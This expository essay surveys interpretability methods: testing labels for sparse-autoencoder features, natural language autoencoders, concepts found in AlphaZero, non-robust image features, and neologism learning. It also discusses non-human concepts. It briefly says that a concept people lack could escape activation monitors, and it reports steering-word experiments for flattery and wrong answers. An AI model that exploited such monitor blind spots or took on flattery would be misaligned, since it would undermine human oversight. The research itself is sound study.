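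| Bidirectionality | Can verbs be arguments, as well as nouns predicates? | Do texts that fit the label activate the feature, as well as the reverse? |
| Compositionality | Does a word's meaning change predictably in a new position? | Does changing the feature change the output as the label predicts? |
| Exhaustiveness | Does the claim hold for the whole vocabulary? | Does the label hold in a random sample? |

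*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a practical way to test a label across the whole range of activation strengths. It divides each feature's non-zero activations into quarters by strength. The labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter. A different language model then predicts, from the label alone, which of up to 100 new excerpts activate the feature. Half of these excerpts come from across the four quarters, and half are random texts that do not activate the feature. A harder version replaces the random texts with ones that activate a feature with a similar direction.

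Researchers test the other direction by writing new texts that fit the label and checking whether the feature activates on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this approach as a complement to the usual score. The new texts matter because a label based on known examples can fit all of those examples by accident, as "third-person singular verbs" did.

McCann proposes a further check for labels that are too broad. For each feature, a researcher finds the eight other features that fire on the most similar texts. A language model then reads the label and two texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only one of the similar features, and judges which text fits the label better. If the label "plural nouns" fits both features, the language model will be right about half the time, however well the label scored before. McCann has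 not yet run this test on a set of features, and it needs about 32 times as many judgements as an ordinary score.

To test a feature's effect, researchers turn it up or down and compare the output with a prediction they wrote beforehand. Without a written prediction, almost any change can seem to fit a label like "formal language".

The sample should be random because hand-picked cases make a claim look stronger than it is, as the chosen word list did for Mundari. To test a single label, researchers should sample from all the kinds of text and all the languages that the model handles. To test how well an SAE's labels work in general, they should sample the features too, as the design above does by testing 100 random features alongside the 100 whose removal did the most damage.

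### An invented example

The following feature and its figures are invented. A feature in a multilingual model fires most strongly on news reports about crime, and an automatic labeller calls it "criminal allegations". Many of its weaker activations are in sports news and folk tales, so a researcher suggests the label "hearsay", meaning anything the writer has learned from somebody else, which would cover both "reportedly" and "legend has it".

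A Turkish speaker suggests something wider. In Turkish, *Ali geldi* means that Ali came, while *Ali gelmiş* means that he came but the speaker didn't see it. Someone may have told the speaker, or the speaker may have noticed Ali's coat in the hall. Linguists call this category indirect evidentiality. The researcher tests all three labels:

| Invented result | "Criminal allegations" | "Hearsay" | "Indirect evidence" |
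|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter of activations that fit | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Weakest quarter of activations that fit | 10% | 54% | 90% |
| New texts from the label that activate the feature | 31% | 88% | 85% |
| Random sample of activations that fit | 40% | 74% | 94% |

The labels are almost indistinguishable on the strongest activations but differ on the weakest quarter. With 50 texts per quarter, the standard error of a figure near 54% is about seven percentage points, so the gap between 54% and 90% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

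"Hearsay" does slightly better than "indirect evidence" when the researcher starts from the label and checks whether the feature activates. A label that is too narrow should do well on this test, because nearly everything it covers activates the feature, even though the feature also activates on other things. Testing in only that direction would have favoured "hearsay", the wrong label.

The researcher then predicts that turning the feature up will change Turkish verb endings from *-di* to *-miş*. The endings change in 62 of 100 sentences, compared with 3 of 100 for a random direction of the same strength. The label "criminal allegations" gives no reason to expect this. The remaining 6% of the random sample could be noise or a result of absorption. The researcher can check for absorption using a probe that detects indirect evidence.

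This feature is judged a failure, and the labeller is at fault. English has no everyday word for the category, but Turkish speakers use that category whenever they choose between the two endings.

### Clusters that matched no listed category

Researchers had the same difficulty before automatic labelling existed. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues compared seven language models with a fixed list of human categories. They gave each model sentences from news articles, collected the activations for about 25,000 words in up to ten contexts each, and grouped each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters. The human categories included parts of speech, word endings, shared strings of letters, capitalisation, and groups of related meanings from WordNet, a dictionary database.

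A cluster counted as aligned if at least 90% of it matched a category. The share of aligned clusters ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. Some of the unaligned clusters combined several properties in a way that no category on the list explained well.

These figures don't measure how many of the models' concepts matched human categories. The list included meaningless strings of letters, which accounted for many of the matches in XLM-R because it splits words into small pieces. Conversely, a cluster that matched a category people use, such as indirect evidence, could miss the threshold because that category was not on the list. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, though they report similar results with other numbers.

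Fahim Dalvi, one of Sajjad's co-authors, led a related study in which people interpreted clusters in BERT. Since 2023, most researchers have instead asked a language model to write a free description, without a fixed list of labels. Feldhus and Kopf find that these descriptions are often too general and vary with the prompt and the model that writes them. They also see growing demand for tests of a label's effect on output, which the cluster studies did not include.

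### Translating activations into text

Newer tools turn an activation directly into text, so nobody has to search for examples first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, each starting from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a description, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training makes the following error small on average:

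$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

An SAE is also trained to rebuild $h$, but from a list of numbers instead of the few paragraphs of English that an NLA uses. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

One test used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the next one, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were then "mouse" and "house". The description therefore contained some, but not all, of what the model used.

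NLA explanations also often contain false claims. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

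An NLA describes a whole activation, and an unmatched feature may be only a small part of it. A researcher could collect descriptions at many tokens where the feature fires, compare them with descriptions at similar tokens where it doesn't, and treat any theme that recurs only where the feature fires as a candidate label.

Critics object that a tool trained to write ordinary language may force unfamiliar structure into familiar words. It might label an odd internal pattern "deception" or "fear" because those are the nearest words available. The training partly supports this objection. Before the main stage, the verbalizer and reconstructor learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, and a penalty in the main stage helped keep the descriptions readable. The NLAs kept the style of those summaries throughout.

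Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions worked as a secret code. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meanings. This doesn't answer the objection, because an approximate description in familiar words would pass the same check. Anything with no good description could be in the 20–40% of the variation that the NLAs don't explain, along with ordinary details that they leave out.

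For a particular feature, researchers could test the objection by measuring the activation and its reconstruction along the feature's direction $v$:

$$h \cdot v \quad \text{and} \quad R(V(h)) \cdot v$$

If the two numbers rise and fall together over many tokens, the description captures the feature, and deleting one claim at a time may show which words are responsible. If the reconstruction stays flat where the feature fires, the description omits the feature, even if it sounds plausible.

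Another approach is to generate examples of a concept before naming it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write texts that match a given direction. One activation came from a passage that implied a war by mentioning a telegram and a ration book, but never used the word. All eight generated texts mentioned war, compared with three of eight NLA descriptions. For the Spanish word *día* ("day"), the counts were six and zero. These are selected cases, so they don't show which method is better overall. A researcher who works from examples is under less pressure to accept a familiar word, but still has to find what the examples have in common.

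Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Because NLAs make false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them to suggest hypotheses, then check these with other methods. An NLA's description is likewise only a candidate label until it passes the four tests.

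### When the model has learned the category badly

Sometimes the fault is in the model rather than the label. If a feature fires on most words for relatives but not on "nephew" or "aunt", and absorption doesn't explain the exceptions, the model may have only partly learned the category. Researchers can investigate this with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Cammarata followed one neuron in this way. At first it detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects things that might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

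Tracking an SAE feature across checkpoints is harder, because an SAE trained on each checkpoint may divide the activations differently. Researchers can choose one set of test words, including the exceptions, and record which of them activate the closest matching feature at each checkpoint. If "nephew" starts activating it late in training and "aunt" still doesn't by the end, the category is probably half-learned. Further training on texts about families should then bring the feature closer to the human category. If the exceptions stay the same despite plenty of examples, half-learning is a poor explanation.

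A category can also depend on a quirk of the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian, on very little evidence. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, so guessing a hidden first language was the right way to predict those answers.

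A feature for "English text by a person who is really Russian" would look like a strange new concept to a labeller who had never seen the faulty training examples. Finding those examples makes them a likely explanation for the feature. Retraining without them is a stronger test, because the feature should weaken or disappear if they caused it. When retraining is too expensive, researchers can write new texts that break the suspected link, just as pictures of wolves without snow would expose a classifier that relies on snow.

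If the feature instead keeps its boundary through the late checkpoints and still improves the model's predictions on text from new sources, it is hard to call a mistake. It may be a pattern that the model can use successfully although people don't, like the texture of sweaters for image classifiers.

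## Showing that a model has a concept people lack

A pattern that a model uses successfully although people don't is a candidate for the third verdict, a non-human concept. The verdict needs positive evidence of three kinds:

- When researchers change the feature, the model's output changes as they predicted.
- No modest combination of human labels predicts the feature's activity and effects equally well.
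- The feature helps the model on new data.

Few researchers have looked for such evidence. Barez and colleagues say that concepts that matter to a model but don't fit human categories are underexplored. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar criteria, but its examples are hypothetical.

### Testing a feature that has no name

Researchers normally use a feature's label to predict what an intervention on it will do. If the feature has no label, they can turn it up on one set of texts, look for a regular effect, write it down, and test it on a fresh set. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter "a". Researchers would compare its effect with that of random directions of the same strength, since any large change to the model's activations can disturb the output.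 A specific effect would show that the model uses the feature, but not that the concept is non-human, because anyone can state even an odd rule like this one in a sentence.

To find out whether human labels are enough, researchers can try to predict the feature's activation $z$ from labels $c_1, \dots, c_k$, each of which is 1 on tokens that fit the label and 0 elsewhere:

$$\hat{z} = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j$$

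Researchers choose the weights $w_j$ on one set of texts and measure the error on another. The second set is essential because a list of 1,000 labels contains about 166 million groups of three, and some will fit any small sample by luck. Products such as $c_1c_2$ can represent combinations like "plural and in a legal text".

Researchers must judge how many labels count as "modest", but they can use features with accepted labels as a standard. If two or three labels predict most of those features well and even thirty predict the unmatched feature badly, the difference needs explaining. Researchers can also replace $z$ with $\hat{z}$ inside the model. If the output stays the same, the labels capture what the model uses, and any remaining error in $\hat{z}$ is unimportant.

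Even when the labels on a list clearly fail to describe a model's concept, this shows only that the list lacks the concept, not that people do. A list compiled by English speakers might omit indirect evidentiality, which Turkish speakers mark on their verbs to show that they inferred an event or heard about it from someone else.

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that some sets of activations have no human description. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If activations vary continuously, there are too many sets of activations to number this way, so most have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, $N$, but these still form $2^N$ sets, far too many for each to have a short description. The argument is valid, but it applies equally to a thermometer. Most sets of temperatures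 have no description either, and this does not show that thermometers have concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which of these sets a model uses.

For the third kind of evidence, researchers remove the feature and measure how much worse the model predicts text from sources it has never seen. If accuracy drops, that suggests the feature tracks a pattern that holds beyond the training data. But new data can share a quirk with the training data. For example, the features behind Claude's mistaken replies in Russian would have helped it predict any new examples with the same translation fault.

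### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's self-taught network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the same system for concepts that human players lack.

They started with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations, so they could compare the continuation it chose with worse ones that it rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations $t$ moves into the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

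$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

Such a direction represents something the better plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them by testing whether another network could learn from them, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. Training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

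The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own. From each set they derived a list of basic directions, $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's, and measured how well $k$ of them could rebuild $v$:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

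A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the concept than human games do. Requiring a positive score for every $k$ tested removed another 27.1% of the concepts. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games, so a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely use could still score as novel. Schut and colleagues note that people often choose safer moves because they have limited time and energy.

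They tested the surviving concepts on four current or former world champions: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions (25%) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47%). The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

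Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If the lesson had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the mix of rises and falls implies at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

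The players may also have learned something more general from AlphaZero's solutions, such as to look for strange moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, but a comparison group that studied solutions for unrelated concepts would have tested it. The scores may also understate learning, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

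One puzzle illustrates the new concepts. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking the opponent to chase it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king, so sacrificing the queen a few moves later became worthwhile in the long term. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues claim only that combining them in such positions is new. They admit that it may not be clear what unites the examples of this concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterwards.

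They also linked the concept to human-labelled ones, most strongly to gaining space and to recapturing material. These links help describe the concept, but they would need the regression described above to know whether a few such labels could replace it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed AlphaZero's activations along directions for concepts that people had labelled, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the method for finding directions, but the new concepts would need the same test. The best evidence for the new concepts is that a student network, and probably some grandmasters, learned something that worked in new positions.

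### Image patterns that people don't see

Image classifiers provide older and stronger evidence that a network can use patterns people miss. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people notice no change, yet a classifier gives a different answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these examples to patterns in the data that predict the class but that a tiny alteration can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features, where "feature" means a property of the picture rather than a direction inside the network.

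Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $f(x)$ measures how strongly picture $x$ shows a pattern. The pattern is useful if its sign tends to match the class, so that $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is non-robust if the average becomes negative once an adversary may add the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

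To show that such patterns exist in ordinary pictures, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, then labelled each photograph with that answer. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat". New networks trained on them could still classify ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When the wrong answers were random, only the invisible patterns connected the pictures to their labels, so the networks must have learned from those patterns.

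This is excellent evidence that the patterns help on new data, and altering them changes a classifier's answer. It is less clear whether people lack the concept. Ilyas and colleagues describe the patterns as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a pattern can be too faint to see and still be easy to understand. The later *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) credits commenters with visualising some useful non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many such patterns are small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If so, people would already have words for these patterns and would only have failed to apply them.

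In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner asks whether the patterns are proper objects of scientific study or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. A lens flare, for example, is a bright streak that forms inside a camera. It can help someone predict where the sun was, although no streak existed in the sky. Unlike an SAE's artefacts, Buckner's would belong to the model and influence its answers. They could appear in several networks with similar designs, so finding the same pattern in a second network would not rule out an artefact.

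*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which seem to be blind spots of one set of weights. A bug isn't evidence of a concept, because it doesn't help the network with anything. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were useful to networks that learn from labelled pictures but much less useful to those that learn without labels. A concept such as "wheel" should help with many tasks, so patterns that help only with the kind of task that revealed them look more like shortcuts.

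### New words for a model's concepts

With language models, researchers can also give a concept a new word and ask the model what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this in the position paper that assumes humans and machines divide up the world differently. They consider the objection that these differences will disappear as models improve, and reply that people still can't reason about adversarial examples and that superhuman systems will have knowledge that people lack. The image experiments and the AlphaZero study support parts of this reply, with the reservations already given.

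In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method by adding one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. Each training question ended with "Give me a [new word] answer" and came with an answer that showed the concept and a default answer that didn't.

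Let $\Delta_c$ be the change in the log probability of the answer that shows the concept, compared with the original model, and $\Delta_r$ the change for the default answer. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big)-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The left-hand term rewards the word for favouring the desired answer over the default one, and the right-hand term rewards it for making the desired answer more likely than before.

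Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions of the word, although it had never seen a definition. For a word trained on wrong answers, the model described answers with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. A second model had first condensed the longer descriptions into one instruction. The table shows how much of the difference between default answers and training answers each method reproduced. Figures above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

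| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a description in ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word. The gap was largest for frequent use of "like", a concept people can state in four words. A model's failure to describe a word is therefore poor evidence that the word stands for something people can't understand.

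In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the new word. When asked for a "lack answer", Gemma gave answers averaging 15.8 sentences instead of 42.9, and reduced a tiramisu recipe to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median length for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from the same company, also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. People would not expect "lack" to have this effect, but the concept it triggers, answering briefly, is a familiar one.

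Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the method on Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). A new word for short answers reproduced 95.5% of the difference, and an ordinary instruction 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the new word reached 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When asked about the word for child-suitable answers, the model sometimes invented others, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. An invented word is not evidence of a new concept, and Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, which the model had rarely seen in answers.

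People specified nearly all of these concepts in advance. The closest to a machine's own concept was "an answer that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable than a reference answer". Few people could recognise such answers. Gemma produced them 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained a new word that Gemma had learned together with words for "short" and "numerical". The new word captured something that was hard to convey with a few examples, though the concept can still be defined in one sentence.

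To apply the method to an unmatched feature, researchers could train a word on answers that activate the feature strongly, with weakly activating answers for contrast. They would then ask the model to describe the word and check whether the description activates the feature on new questions. A failed description would be hard to interpret. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the same research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

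### Whether a teachable concept was ever non-human

If a grandmaster fully masters one of AlphaZero's concepts and can discuss it with other players, it is a human concept by Freiesleben's standard. One could say that it was non-human before, as "smartphone" was a century ago, or that it was never foreign to human thought, because the grandmaster was always able to form it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson made a general argument of the second kind in 1974. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* addresses the claim that different people or cultures organise experience through different systems of concepts. Davidson ties these systems, or schemes, to languages. If we can translate one language into another, their speakers can share a scheme, so a different scheme would need a language we can't translate.

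Wrisley (2011), in *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, sets out Davidson's argument. If translation fails completely, we have to explain what makes the foreign scheme a scheme at all. The natural answer is that it fits the world, meaning that its sentences are largely true. But Davidson holds that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from our ability to translate it. If translation fails only in part, we have to interpret the rest by assuming that the speakers mostly agree with us. Any remaining disagreement could then be about facts rather than concepts, and we have no way to tell which. So neither kind of failure gives us grounds for saying that the speakers have a different conceptual scheme from ours.

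Davidson observes that historians who claim scientific revolutions replaced one conceptual scheme with another describe the old scheme in modern language. Similarly, Schut and colleagues explain AlphaZero's plans using familiar chess terms such as "space", "weakness" and "sacrifice".

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a reply to Davidson, denies that the absence of untranslatable languages rules out alternative schemes. It builds counterexamples from Davidson's own work and claims that his argument equivocates. Grammar illustrates the gap it points to, between understanding another group's categories and using them. Topping and Dungca's grammar of Chamorro puts the words for "go", "big" and "person" in one class. A linguist can explain that class in English, so translation succeeds, but grammars of English don't group those three words together.

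That is enough to call the concept non-human, which doesn't require that people could never acquire it. Davidson's argument seriously challenges only the stronger claim that there are concepts people could never acquire. Even against that claim, the argument applies better to people than to networks. With an unknown language, we have only what speakers say and do, while researchers studying a network can also measure a feature, change it and see whether it helps on new data. A follower of Davidson could reply that these tests reveal a useful pattern without showing that it means anything. The practical problem would remain, because a monitor would still miss whatever the pattern controls.

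### Missing words, slow learning and human limits

A concept can be missing from human language for several reasons, some much more important than others. People may understand it but have no word for it, they may need long practice to learn it, or it may exceed what a human brain can remember or perceive.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether people have learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict it on new examples. Researchers could show volunteers texts on which a feature does or doesn't fire, then ask them to predict whether it fires on each of 100 new texts, half of each kind. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, with a standard error of 5, so a score of 70 would be clear evidence of learning. A control group should practise on an unrelated feature, to allow for general improvement.

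If a short definition is enough for a high score, people lacked only a word for the concept. The concept of answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability is an intermediate case, because anyone can understand the definition but would need the model to apply it. The other concepts in the new-word experiments already had names.

If people can't learn a concept from a definition but their scores rise with practice, they can learn it slowly. The AlphaZero study provides the best evidence of such concepts, though the evidence is modest. The players had only four puzzles per concept to learn from, and they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves afterwards. Longer training might have closed the gap, or shown that some of the concepts depend on calculations that no player can complete at the board.

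If practice doesn't help, researchers should try aids before concluding that the concept is out of reach. People can't perceive the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied without aids, but magnifying them or increasing the contrast may reveal whiskers or a texture. Written notes can make up for a lack of memory. If a feature followed a table of 10,000 unrelated cases, nobody could memorise the table, but anyone could look up the answer. Such a table would also fit badly with Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with the irrelevant information removed. None of the three cases is an example of a concept beyond human understanding, which would have to be compact enough for a model to apply to new cases yet impossible for people to grasp even with practice, magnification and notes.
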